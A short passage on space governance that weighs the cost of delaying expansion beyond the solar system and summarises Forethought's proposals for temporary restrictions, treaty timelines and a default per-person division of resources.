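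Waiting would put very few galaxies out of reach. By a rough calculation, the edge of the reachable region is about 13 billion light-years away and gets about one light-year closer with each year of delay, so humanity loses around one galaxy a year out of 4.1 billion. The danger is that someone else won't wait. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even civilisations with no use for the universe might grab it to keep others from taking it.

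Forethought suggests temporary restrictions that would begin only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. That might be too late, because if the space economy doubled every year from that point, it would overtake the Earth's in less than seven years. The Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to come into force. The Moon Agreement postponed creating a system for sharing resources until mining was about to become feasible, and its parties still don't have one.

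Forethought also proposes that new space laws include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. States could accept this now without deciding who gets what. They could add a default division, such as equal shares per person, that would apply if they hadn't agreed on another by a certain date. Powerful states would then gain nothing by stalling, which might also lead them to reject the default.
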